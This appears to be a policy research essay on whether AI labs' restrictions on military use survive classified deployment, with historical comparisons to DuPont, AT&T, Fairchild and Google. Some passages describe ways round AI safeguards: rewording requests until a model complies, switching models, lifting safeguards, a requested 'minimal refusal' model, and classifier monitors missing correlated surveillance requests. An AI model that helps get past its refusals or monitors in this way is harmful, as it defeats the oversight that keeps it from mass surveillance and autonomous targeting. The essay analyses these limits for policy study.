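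To remove those refusals or build a successor, the government would need people who know how to train frontier models. But researchers at a nationalized lab could resign immediately, because the Thirteenth Amendment bans forced labor and the Defense Production Act's power to impose contracts excludes employment contracts.

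## Whether limits on military use hold after a contract is signed

A lab that willingly supplies the military has more reason to worry that the military will ignore the agreed terms than that the government will force it to cooperate. Once soldiers are using its model on a classified network, the lab may not know what they do with it, and may be unable to stop them if it finds out.

### Five kinds of limit

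Suppliers rely on five kinds of limit, usually several at once. The table shows how each works on a classified network.

| Limit | Who can change it | Who can see a breach | What the supplier can do about one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published policy | The supplier, at any time | Mainly the customer | Object, or stop supplying if the contract allows it |
| Contract clause | Both parties together, but the government can change any law or policy the clause refers to | Mainly the customer | Object, sue or try to end the contract |
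| Trained refusals | The supplier, by training a new version, which the military may decline to install | The user, who sees what the model refuses and what it accepts | Train the next version differently |
| Control of where the model runs | Whoever operates the servers, within the contract | The operator, if it keeps logs and may read them | Block requests or cut off access, if the supplier is the operator |
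| Cleared company staff | The supplier picks them; the military grants clearance and access | The staff, for work the military lets them see | Raise it with officials, though staff may be unable to tell their own executives |

A published policy is weak by itself because the supplier can rewrite it, as OpenAI did with its military ban in January 2024. A contract clause is harder to change because both sides must agree. Both give the supplier grounds to object after a forbidden use, if it finds out, but neither physically prevents that use.

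Trained refusals work even when nobody from the company is watching, but users can reword a request until the model accepts it or send it to a different model. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026), a conceptual paper, argues that militaries should make it easy to switch models. It proposes that the state own the refusal rules, the choice of model version and the logs, and treat each lab's model as a replaceable part. In such a system, a refusal would keep one lab's model out of a forbidden use, but the military could still use another model for it.

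By February 2026, OpenAI, Google and xAI had also lifted their ordinary safeguards on the Pentagon's unclassified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). One source thought this mattered little on unclassified systems because people would mostly use them to make PowerPoint slides.

Control of the servers could be the strongest limit, but the lab may not have it. Palantir and Amazon Web Services operated the secure software and cloud services that hosted Claude (Fortune, 2026).

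Company staff with security clearances can watch the work from inside, but secrecy rules restrict whom they can tell. In letters that Senator Warner's office (2026) published in March, six senators asked suppliers, including OpenAI, xAI and Amazon Web Services, whether cleared engineers had any way to alert uncleared executives to misuse, and whether the contracts limited what a company could tell Congress. A company could be unable to act on a breach that one of its employees knows about, because the employee can't describe classified details to a chief executive who lacks a clearance.

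### What Anthropic could see

Accounts differ on how much Anthropic could see of the Pentagon's use of Claude. During the negotiations, one source told Axios that the company had visibility and was confident the military was following its policies, while another source doubted it. thezvi reported that Anthropic's engineers could monitor queries and that its classifiers could flag requests for later analysis.

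In court, Anthropic said it lacked the access needed to disable Claude or alter its behaviour during operations, according to AI News' *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026). It also said it had no visibility into a deployed model, Axios reported in April. Judge Lin accepted that account.

In negotiations, it helped Anthropic to show that its limits worked, and in court, it helped to show that the company could not interfere with a military operation. Both accounts could be true if engineers on site saw some of the work with the military's permission while the company had no connection of its own. In that case, Anthropic depended on the military to find out whether the military had broken the limits.

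### A ban that depends on other rules

OpenAI has published more of its classified agreement than any other lab, though only excerpts. The Pentagon may use OpenAI's system for "all lawful purposes". The system may not "independently direct autonomous weapons", but this ban applies only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". A ban on other high-stakes decisions has a similar condition.

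The condition removes most of the ban's effect, as a comparison with an unconditional ban shows.

| Situation | OpenAI's published clause | A ban without the condition |
|---|---|---|
| A rule requires a person to control the weapon | Forbids the use, which already breaks the rule | Forbids the use |
| No rule requires it | Allows the use | Forbids the use |
| The Pentagon repeals the policy that required it | Stops forbidding the use | Still forbids the use |

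Other rules therefore already forbid everything the clause forbids. The clause still adds a little, because an officer who violated an internal Pentagon policy would also put the department in breach of contract, giving OpenAI grounds to object.

The limit in the first row of the table may cover very few weapons. Warren noted in July 2026 that no law prohibits lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's main policy on them, Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Warren asked how the department decides what is appropriate. If it decided that a weapon could appropriately select and attack targets on its own, OpenAI's clause would probably not apply to that weapon.

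OpenAI says today's standards will continue to bind the Pentagon even if laws or policies change. Katrina Mulligan, who leads its national security partnerships, wrote that the company intended "applicable law" to mean the law when the contract was signed. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) argues that the published wording doesn't achieve this. A contract that permits "lawful" use normally refers to the law at the time of the use. Parties who want the law at signing to keep applying can add a "freezing clause". These clauses appear mainly in international investment agreements, and the excerpts OpenAI published contain none.

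Some of the cited precedents fit the problem less well. In 1911, the Supreme Court let a railroad stop honoring two passengers' lifetime free passes because Congress had since banned such passes. That case shows that a new prohibition overrides an old contract, whereas OpenAI worries that a later government will permit more. A buyer can promise to do less than the law allows, and that promise wouldn't conflict with a looser law.

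The better objection is that the published terms make no such promise about weapons. They refer to "Department policy" without a date. The only dated reference, to the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, is in a sentence about testing. Howard and Versweyveld read that sentence as a description of the directive rather than a commitment. thezvi thought it might fix the current directive in place, but didn't consider the directive much of a practical barrier.

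Even a well-drafted limit on military use might entitle a lab only to money if the government broke it, and money would not keep the lab's model out of a weapon. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), regulators had promised favorable accounting treatment to savings and loan companies, and Congress then abolished it. The new law still applied to the companies, and their remedy was damages.

### The surveillance terms and the March additions

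OpenAI's original terms barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, again citing existing legal authorities. They did not mention data that the government buys from brokers. When asked whether the contract allowed the Pentagon to analyse such data at scale, Mulligan replied that the Pentagon had no legal authority to do so.

She was wrong, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026). A declassified 2022 intelligence report describes government agencies, including the Pentagon, collecting commercial data, and the Defense Intelligence Agency has bought Americans' location records without a warrant. When a contract permits all lawful purposes, a lab that misjudges what the law allows also misjudges which uses it has agreed to.

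Under the additions that OpenAI announced on March 2, the Pentagon may not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, and it "understands" this limit to cover deliberate tracking or monitoring with commercially acquired personal information.

In comments that thezvi collected, Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, described how a determined government lawyer might get around this wording. In foreign-intelligence law, "surveillance" means acquiring the contents of communications, so the lawyer could argue that analysing purchased location records isn't surveillance. "Tracking" and "monitoring" suggest ongoing activity, so a single search for people who visited a certain mosque might not count as either.

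The argument about "surveillance" looks weak because it would give the reference to purchased data almost no effect, and courts usually avoid such readings. The argument about single searches is harder to dismiss. The word "intentionally" may also allow for information on Americans that agencies pick up while looking for foreigners. Carson, who co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, acknowledged that the additions would go beyond current law if the Pentagon applied them in good faith. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called them a significant improvement on surveillance but noted that they did not address autonomous weapons.

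OpenAI also said the Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the company's services without a new agreement. Carson told The Intercept that he didn't believe the contract contained this provision, because it would keep OpenAI's tools out of urgent intelligence work on Iran. Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department national security lawyer, said only releasing the contract could settle what it allowed. Mulligan had told one questioner that she had no obligation to share the contract's language.

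OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly not yet signed their revised agreement on March 3, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026). On May 1, OpenAI said its part in the Pentagon's new classified-network deals was the same agreement it had announced in early March, San Mateo Daily Journal's *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI* reports. Warren was still asking for the full terms in July. The public record in HigherGov shows that the Pentagon extended OpenAI's prototype agreement by a year, to June 2027, and raised its potential value by one dollar, to $1,999,999, but it doesn't show the usage terms.

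### OpenAI's case for cloud deployment

The case for OpenAI's cloud deployment is that software on a server can block a request before the model answers, while a contract clause helps only after a breach. OpenAI also says it could end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms. Government suppliers usually can't end a contract just because the government breaches it, but OpenAI has an "other transaction" agreement, which may give it broader rights.

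The cloud requirement rules out one weapon design, a drone that carries the model on board and keeps working when an enemy jams its radio link. Large frontier models are poorly suited to a drone's computer regardless. thezvi reports that Anthropic thought the requirement made no difference, because such uses would run in the cloud anyway. A model in a data center could still choose targets and send instructions to a weapon while the link worked.

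Keeping the model in the cloud does even less to prevent surveillance, since the cloud is where a military would analyse large datasets. OpenAI has to rely on its classifiers there. They do have one advantage, which is that mass surveillance takes many requests. Suppose a classifier catches only 1% of improper requests. If its chance of catching each one is independent of the others, the probability that 500 requests all get through is

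0.99^500 ≈ 0.7%.

But the classifier's misses may not be independent. A request to match names with locations can look the same whether the names belong to foreign agents or American protesters, so a classifier that can't distinguish the two could miss all 500 requests. OpenAI's staff might recognise the pattern from the surrounding work if the Pentagon let them see enough of it.

OpenAI's right to block a lawful request is also uncertain. According to thezvi, Anthropic and the Pentagon cared so much about the words "all lawful use" because such a clause was believed to bar a supplier from deliberately building safeguards that refused lawful requests. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safeguards. But Altman told employees in March that Hegseth would have ultimate authority over how the Pentagon used the contract, according to a CNBC report cited by The Intercept.

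Google seems to have less control, since it reportedly agreed to change its safety filters on request. Under terms that Reuters relayed from a report but could not verify, the Pentagon should keep Google's system out of mass surveillance at home, and out of autonomous weapons that lack "appropriate human oversight and control". The terms explicitly cover target selection, which OpenAI's published clause does not. But without a veto, Google would in practice have to let the Pentagon decide what oversight and control is appropriate.

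### "Minimal refusal rates"

In September 2026, The Intercept described more than 400 pages of contract files it had obtained. The July 2025 contracts with all four labs anticipated "iterative refinement" of their models for fields including intelligence analysis and "autonomous systems". Google also agreed to brief the Pentagon on how adversaries use AI and to lead seminars on responsible AI.

Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, told The Intercept that this closeness cast some doubt on the labs' supposed limits. The closeness doesn't prove a breach, because an autonomous system isn't necessarily a weapon. But the engineers OpenAI counts on to notice misuse will also be helping the military use the system, and they may be reluctant to report the people they work with every day.

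A version of OpenAI's contract labelled P00003 bears directly on trained refusals. It includes work on "OpenAI Mission Models", which it defines as models for national security uses that "have minimal refusal rates". A separate document, which OpenAI and the government signed on February 6, shows that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded version of P00003. The dispute is over whether that was the version with the refusal clause.

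An OpenAI spokesperson told The Intercept that the document was an earlier Pentagon draft and that the company had rejected the language, according to *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*. But The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. Days later the lawyer said it was not the final version and promised to send the correct one, but gave no date.

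A Pentagon spokesperson then said that the phrase appears in no "active" contract with OpenAI. That is narrower than OpenAI's statement that it never agreed to the phrase, because it would not cover a contract that the two sides had since replaced. The February 27 amendment for classified networks has a section with the same heading about Mission Models, but the government blacked out all the text beneath it.

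The files don't show that OpenAI accepted the clause. It's plausible that a draft was released by mistake, and the company's denial is specific. But the explanation both sides give confirms that the Pentagon asked for such a model. The request is understandable, because the consumer version of ChatGPT refuses to help prioritise targets for drone strikes, and a military that has bought a model for war planning will want fewer refusals like that. Khlaaf thought "minimal refusal" probably meant little or no safeguards. It could also mean a model that refuses a few things and accepts the rest, which is roughly how Claude Gov worked. The released text doesn't specify which requests the model should accept.

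The February 27 amendment also has a section called "System Oversight", which might explain what OpenAI can see and do, but the government blacked out all of it. The released files on Google and xAI have no such section, but The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' classified-network agreements, so we can infer little from its absence. Because the amendment came three days before OpenAI announced its additions on surveillance, we can't tell from it whether those additions became binding.

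### Microsoft and the Israeli military

The clearest example of a supplier enforcing a limit against a military involves Microsoft, acting as a cloud company rather than a frontier lab. In August 2025 the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Israel's signals intelligence agency, Unit 8200, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft's terms of service forbid mass surveillance of civilians. On September 25 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defense ministry.

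Microsoft could do this because it ran the servers, but running them had not revealed the problem. In May, after an earlier review, the company had reported no evidence that the ministry was breaking its terms. Microsoft could not read the customer's files under its privacy commitments, so it relied on its own business records for the second review. Smith credited the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not get.

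The Guardian also reported that the unit had moved the data soon after the August article and planned to put it on Amazon's cloud. Microsoft therefore ended its own part in the surveillance, but the surveillance probably continued. The company kept other contracts with the Israeli military.

A lab whose model runs on a classified American network would have a harder time enforcing its limits. Sources who disclosed a misuse could face prosecution, so journalists might never learn of it. Even if the lab found out, to stop the misuse it would need the kind of control over the servers that Anthropic told the courts it lacked.

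### The school in Minab

A missile hit an elementary school in Minab on February 28, 2026, killing an estimated 120 children. Central Command was using Claude at the time, and Anthropic's original contract, including both of its limits, was still in force because the six-month phase-out had just begun.

Nobody has publicly established that Claude had any part in the strike. Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic’s battle with the Pentagon* cites a New York Times report that preliminary Pentagon investigations found the United States at fault and pointed to outdated targeting data. According to a Science Friday broadcast, American officials also told the Times that AI was probably not to blame.

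In a June interview, Amodei said that Anthropic didn't know how the military had used Claude, but that the use hadn't violated its policies (Manson and Chang, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Doesn’t Know If Claude Used in Iran School Strike*). He added that he thought the military had obeyed the principle that "a human makes the final decision".

Amodei could consistently say that a human made the decision and that he didn't know how Claude was used. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026) objects that he couldn't know the first without knowing how the model was used, but he needed to know only whether an officer approved the strike. If one did, the strike was not the work of a fully autonomous weapon, whatever Claude had contributed. Without access to the military's records, though, he had to take even the approval on trust.

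The larger problem is that Anthropic's ban on fully autonomous weapons covers so little. If Claude had wrongly put a school on a target list and an officer had approved the list after a few seconds, the ban would still have permitted that use. Manson and Chang report that Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once directed Project Maven, worries that officers will use the time AI saves to make more decisions rather than better ones.

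To address this, a limit would have to specify what a person must check before approving a target, or how long the check must take. The lab would then need the military's records to find out whether people had complied. Amodei has not asked for such a limit, and he told Manson and Chang that policy had to stay with military decision makers.

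## What happened to earlier suppliers and to labs in other countries

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon involved one company and one government over less than a year. If states inevitably bring every leading supplier of a strategic technology into defense work, they should have done so with earlier technologies, and governments outside the United States should be doing it now.

### DuPont leaves Hanford and returns to nuclear work

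In autumn 1942 General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted DuPont to design, build and operate the reactors and separation plants that would make plutonium for atomic bombs. He told the company that the outcome of the war might depend on its answer. DuPont was reluctant because it thought regular production by 1945 was unlikely, and because the project would take technical staff it was already short of.

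DuPont accepted atomic weapons work in the Second World War on unusual terms, according to OSTI's *DuPont Company*, a history from the US Department of Energy. DuPont insisted on complete control of the work. The government paid its costs, protected it against losses and kept any patents, and the company took a fee of one dollar. DuPont had made 40% of the smokeless powder the Allies used in the First World War, and critics had called the company a "merchant of death" for profiting from it. Its president, Walter Carpenter, said DuPont did not intend to stay in atomic weapons after the Second World War.

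He kept to that. In September 1945 DuPont asked Groves to find another company to run Hanford, the plutonium works in Washington State, and promised to stay only until the end of October 1946. The secretary of war pleaded with Carpenter to stay on, but he politely declined. General Electric took over in September 1946, and Physics Today's *Plutonium Production* (1951) reports that the government later extended General Electric's contract to 1956.

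DuPont stayed out of the bomb program for less than four years. In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had inherited the program, asked it to build new reactors at Savannah River in South Carolina. DuPont again demanded full responsibility, and also asked for a letter from President Truman confirming that national security required the work. It again accepted a fee of $1, and the two sides renewed the contract every five years, as the Los Angeles Times (1988) reported. DuPont ran the plant until 1989, when Westinghouse took over amid reports of safety problems.

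The government therefore let DuPont, the most experienced plutonium producer in the world, leave, but this was in peacetime and General Electric was available. When the government asked again, after the Soviet Union had tested a bomb, DuPont agreed. This fits the view that a state can get the supplier it wants once it is frightened enough, although here the government asked and did not order. The case fits much less well with the view that suppliers become dependent on defense work. DuPont had begun as an explosives maker but was a diversified chemical company by the 1940s. It made material for nuclear weapons for 38 years without earning a profit that could make it dependent on the work.

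### AT&T and the antitrust suit

The commission had asked a similar favor of AT&T in 1949, when it wanted an industrial manager for Sandia, the New Mexico laboratory that engineered the non-nuclear parts of atomic bombs. The University of California had run Sandia as an offshoot of Los Alamos but asked to be released, because its regents thought a university should not be associated with ordnance in peacetime. The university gave up Sandia but kept managing Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs.

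On May 13, Truman wrote to AT&T's president, Leroy Wilson, offering the company the chance to perform "an exceptional service in the national interest." Four months earlier, Truman's Justice Department had sued to break up AT&T, which owned both the telephone network and Western Electric, the company that made its equipment. According to *Contracting in the National Interest* (Furman, 1988), Wilson wanted assurance that running Sandia would not count against AT&T in court. The commission's lawyers consulted the Justice Department, which saw no antitrust reason to delay the contract. The commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, then left Wilson with the impression that nobody was planning to press the suit. Wilson accepted on July 1, on condition that AT&T take no profit or fee.

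The Justice Department refused to formally postpone the suit, though in practice the case did not move until 1951. But the 1956 settlement let AT&T keep Western Electric, and over the years the Defense Department became the company's ally in its antitrust battles. Furman argues that AT&T had little to gain from Sandia except goodwill, but his history was a Sandia publication, written while AT&T still managed the laboratory, and it probably understates the value of that goodwill. Keeping Western Electric was surely worth more than any management fee. Nobody can show that managing Sandia secured that result, since AT&T did plenty of other defense work, but Wilson's concerns show how a company can have reasons to please the government that never appear in its military revenue. AI labs that need permits and export licenses are in a similar position.

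AT&T managed Sandia for 44 years and then left for commercial reasons. By 1992 it was concentrating on profit and foreign markets, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AT&T to Quit as Manager of Weapons Lab*, and the Energy Department was pressing contractors to accept liability for accidents and pollution. AT&T stayed until its contract ended in September 1993. Its replacement, Martin Marietta, soon to be part of Lockheed Martin, took a fee, unlike AT&T. A Honeywell subsidiary took over in 2017, according to Sandia Lab News' *Timeline shows key negotiations that launched Sandia Lab* (2019). The laboratory grew from 1,720 people in 1949 to 12,920 in 2019.

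### Fairchild and the federal share of the chip market

Microchips are a closer parallel to AI because they were a general-purpose technology with many competing suppliers. In the late 1950s the American military wanted smaller, more reliable electronics for its missiles. Each service ran its own research program, but none produced the design that succeeded. That design was the integrated circuit, which puts a whole circuit on one piece of material. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments and Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor invented it without government money.

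The federal government paid for little of the invention of semiconductors but bought nearly all of the early product. *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (Bego, 2026) is therefore about half right when it traces Silicon Valley's origins to defense contracting and lists semiconductors among the technologies built under Cold War military contracts. The figures below, from the RAND paper *Anteing Up* (Slomovic, 1988), cover all federal buyers, including NASA, so the military's own share was smaller.

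| Year | Total integrated circuit sales | Sales to the federal government | Federal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $4 million | $4 million | 100% |
| 1963 | $16 million | $15 million | 94% |
| 1964 | $41 million | $35 million | 85% |
| 1965 | $79 million | $57 million | 72% |
| 1966 | $148 million | $78 million | 53% |
| 1967 | $228 million | $98 million | 43% |
| 1968 | $312 million | $115 million | 37% |

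Federal purchases rose nearly 29-fold in six years, but the federal share fell by almost two-thirds because other customers' purchases grew even faster, from almost nothing to $197 million. The industry stopped depending on the government, its first customer.

Fairchild had bet on the commercial market. In a 1975 interview, published as the IEEE History Center's *Oral-History*, Noyce recalled that military money never paid for more than 4% of the company's research. Fairchild was glad to sell chips to the government, including those in the Apollo guidance computer, and used the high prices to pay for developing cheaper chips for commercial computers. But it did not bid on the circuits for the new Minuteman II missile, because it thought the schedule was impossible. Texas Instruments won a contract for 22 custom circuits in 1962, according to the Computer History Museum's *1962*. Noyce said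 the work occupied Texas Instruments for a couple of years and left the commercial market to Fairchild.

Noyce was describing his own good judgment, so his account should be treated with some caution. Non-federal sales were only about $6 million as late as 1964, so Fairchild was gaining a lead in a market that was still very small. Texas Instruments also did fine. Early military sales had already helped make it the largest independent seller of semiconductors, and it sold its defense business to Raytheon in 1997. Fairchild later declined, but *Robert Noyce and Fairchild Semiconductor, 1957–1968* (2001) attributes this to poor communication between its divisions and bad decisions by its parent company, not a shortage of military contracts.

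As the civilian market grew, the Pentagon became an unattractive customer. It wanted chips that could withstand extreme temperatures and radiation, and suppliers that would keep making the same chip for as long as a weapon stayed in service. By 1979 it was worried enough about falling behind to start a program for very fast military chips, whose cost grew from about $200 million to nearly $1 billion. Intel, which Noyce had co-founded after leaving Fairchild, and Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) both refused to take part, citing the risk that secrecy rules would keep the results out of commercial products. AMD did sell to the military, and *Military Contracting in Silicon Valley* reports that it was at one time the Pentagon's fifth-largest direct supplier of integrated circuits.

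During the Cold War, American military planners were convinced that their advantage depended on electronics, yet Intel, a leading chipmaker, turned down a flagship military chip program and prospered. It developed its next processor, with more than a million transistors, at its own expense. By 1988, only one aircraft was receiving the new military chips. The government paid other companies to do the work Intel had refused. It could also still buy Intel's ordinary chips, which made the refusal much easier to tolerate.

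### Google's four years away, and Lockheed's dependence

Google's refusal in 2018, unlike DuPont's or Fairchild's, was about how the military would use its work. Google had been working on Project Maven's drone-video software since 2017. Thousands of employees signed a letter saying the company should not be in the business of war, and some resigned. In June 2018 Google told staff it would not renew the contract when it expired the following March, and then published principles that ruled out work on weapons.

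Google's withdrawal was partial. In the same principles, Google said it would keep working with militaries in areas such as cybersecurity and training. In October 2018 it did pull out of the competition for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. Microsoft won that contract, and the Pentagon cancelled it in 2021. In December 2022 Google won a place in the replacement, a contract worth up to $9 billion that it shares with Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. It was therefore back in large-scale military work more than two years before it dropped its pledge on weapons.

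Nobody forced Google to return to Pentagon work. The most likely explanation is that it was trying to catch up with Amazon and Microsoft in cloud computing, and the Pentagon is one of the largest cloud customers. Its earlier refusal seems to have done Google very little harm, since its AI research remained among the best in the world. The refusal didn't stop Maven, because Amazon and Microsoft took over the work.

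Lockheed is the main example of the opposite outcome. From the late 1950s, it built Polaris submarine missiles a few miles from Fairchild. Both companies drew on Cold War budgets, but Lockheed's missiles had no civilian buyers. After Lockheed stopped making airliners in the 1980s, it had little civilian business to offset its military work, and in 1995 it merged with Martin Marietta, another defense contractor. A lab could end up in the same position by building systems that only a military could use.

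### What is known about DeepSeek and the Chinese military

China is the hardest case for the view that a lab can stay out of defense work, because the state has many ways to secure a lab's cooperation. A 2017 law requires organizations to support and cooperate with national intelligence work, and government policy encourages civilian companies to share technology with the military. It is much less clear how much the leading Chinese labs actually work for the military.

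The strongest claims about DeepSeek come from American officials. In June 2025 a senior official told Reuters that the company had willingly supported China's military and intelligence services and would probably continue to. The official said that DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the military and its suppliers, and that it had provided services to military research institutes. Reuters could not verify the procurement data. In January 2025 the US government had restricted exports to another lab, Zhipu, on the grounds that its research helped modernise China's military. Zhipu said the decision had no factual basis.

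There is good public evidence that the Chinese military wants to use DeepSeek's models, but it doesn't establish that DeepSeek sold the military anything. Later in 2025 Reuters reported on about a dozen tenders from Chinese military bodies that mentioned DeepSeek. Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, also presented a self-driving military vehicle that it said used the company's models. DeepSeek publishes its models for anyone to download, so a military unit or an arms maker can use them without asking.

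In 2024, researchers linked to the Chinese military described a chatbot for military use that they had built on Meta's Llama. Meta said its license forbade this. Such use did not make Meta a Chinese defense contractor, and the same standard should apply to DeepSeek unless there is evidence of payment, custom work or direct help. If the American official was right about services to research institutes, those services would be such evidence, but the records are not public.

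Leicht thought in March 2025 that Beijing was treating its AI labs much as it treated carmakers and other favored industries, and was far less involved with them than with its main military contractors. The most visible state influence at the time was informal. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was among the business leaders Xi Jinping met that February, a month after DeepSeek's R1 model became famous. Chinese officials have humbled larger technology companies, so a founder honored this way probably knows what the government would like without needing a contract. That makes Chinese labs' military role harder to measure than that of American labs, and the absence of published contracts is weak evidence that they have no such role.

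### France and South Korea

France has dealt with its leading lab more openly. In January 2026 the armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral that gives the armed forces and several related research bodies access to the company's models and software. The ministry's AI agency oversees the agreement, and the models are to run on French infrastructure. Mistral had already agreed in February 2025 to work with Helsing, a German defense company, on AI for military systems. The French state also owns a small stake in Mistral through Bpifrance, a public investment bank.

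The French government wanted a supplier that no foreign government could cut off. Bego expects more countries to see dependence on American or Chinese AI as a weakness and seek "sovereign" alternatives. A government that wants such an alternative is a valuable customer for a lab in a smaller market, and that lab would depend far more on the same contract than a frontier lab would. A military contract worth $100 million a year would be 0.2% of revenue for a lab that earns $50 billion, but 20% for one that earns $500 million. National champions may therefore have a stronger incentive than frontier labs to become contractors in the strong sense.

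South Korea began with civilian industrial policy. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five teams, led by companies such as Naver, SK Telecom and LG, to compete to build domestic foundation models, and offered them processors and data. The competition did not offer a defense contract, but a government that has paid for a lab's computing can later ask for military help and would be in a good position to get it.

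All three governments want a capable domestic lab, but they have pursued it differently. France signed a contract, South Korea offered a subsidy, and China relies on a mixture of law, industrial policy and informal pressure whose military results are mostly hidden. The United States has used contracts, and punished one lab that refused its terms. This shared interest supports the premise that states will want access to AI, but the variety of methods counts against the idea that this leads to one particular relationship with the labs.

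### How far the older cases apply

DuPont, AT&T, Fairchild and Google all supplied the government at some point, and the two that left and were later asked to return did so. None came to depend on military sales as Lockheed did. DuPont, AT&T and Google had large civilian businesses, and Fairchild expected to build one. The government could also find others to do the work these companies declined.

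However, DuPont, Fairchild and Google are famous partly because they said no. Their cases show that a company could refuse and survive, but not how often companies did so. There are fewer histories of small firms that gave up a Pentagon contract and then closed. The chip sales figures are better evidence because they cover a whole industry, though they come from one technology that had an exceptional civilian boom.

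The government was the only customer for integrated circuits in 1962, whereas AI labs had hundreds of millions of civilian users before the Pentagon's first large awards. Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, stresses that commercial industry pays for most AI development. In surveys and interviews, Bowne found that AI companies still saw the Pentagon as an attractive customer, although they disliked the way it buys. That fits a future in which most labs choose to sell to the military but few need to.

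The labs have also been quicker to involve the government than some earlier inventors were. Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, worried that the military would classify the transistor, so in 1948 it told the military about the device only a week before showing it to the public. It had used no government money and was free to wait. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI took their cryptographic discoveries to the government first.

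The larger difference is that AI labs can keep more of what they supply than earlier contractors could. The government owned both Hanford and Savannah River, so it kept the reactors when DuPont left. Most of DuPont's 6,500 workers at Savannah River also stayed and changed employer, as the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989) reported. Changing contractors therefore did not interrupt the government's plutonium supply for long. A chip likewise works without its maker once it is inside a missile. But a lab that hosts its own model can change what the model will do, block a request or end access. Even if the military holds a copy, as it did with Claude, the lab keeps the researchers and the next version.

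This may be why the older suppliers offer so few precedents for Anthropic's position. DuPont and AT&T bargained over profit, liability and management, and Fairchild only over which orders to take. None of them tried to restrict how the government used what it bought, and a chipmaker could not have enforced such a restriction. A lab that hosts its model can enforce one, at least partly. This control gives the lab more bargaining power than Fairchild had, and gives the government a stronger reason to take the control away.

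Under an arrangement like Sandia's, the government could own the data centers, model weights and training code, and pay a company to run them, replacing the company every decade or two. But the staff could resign, as they could from a nationalized lab, and unlike Savannah River's workers, they would have plenty of other civilian employers.
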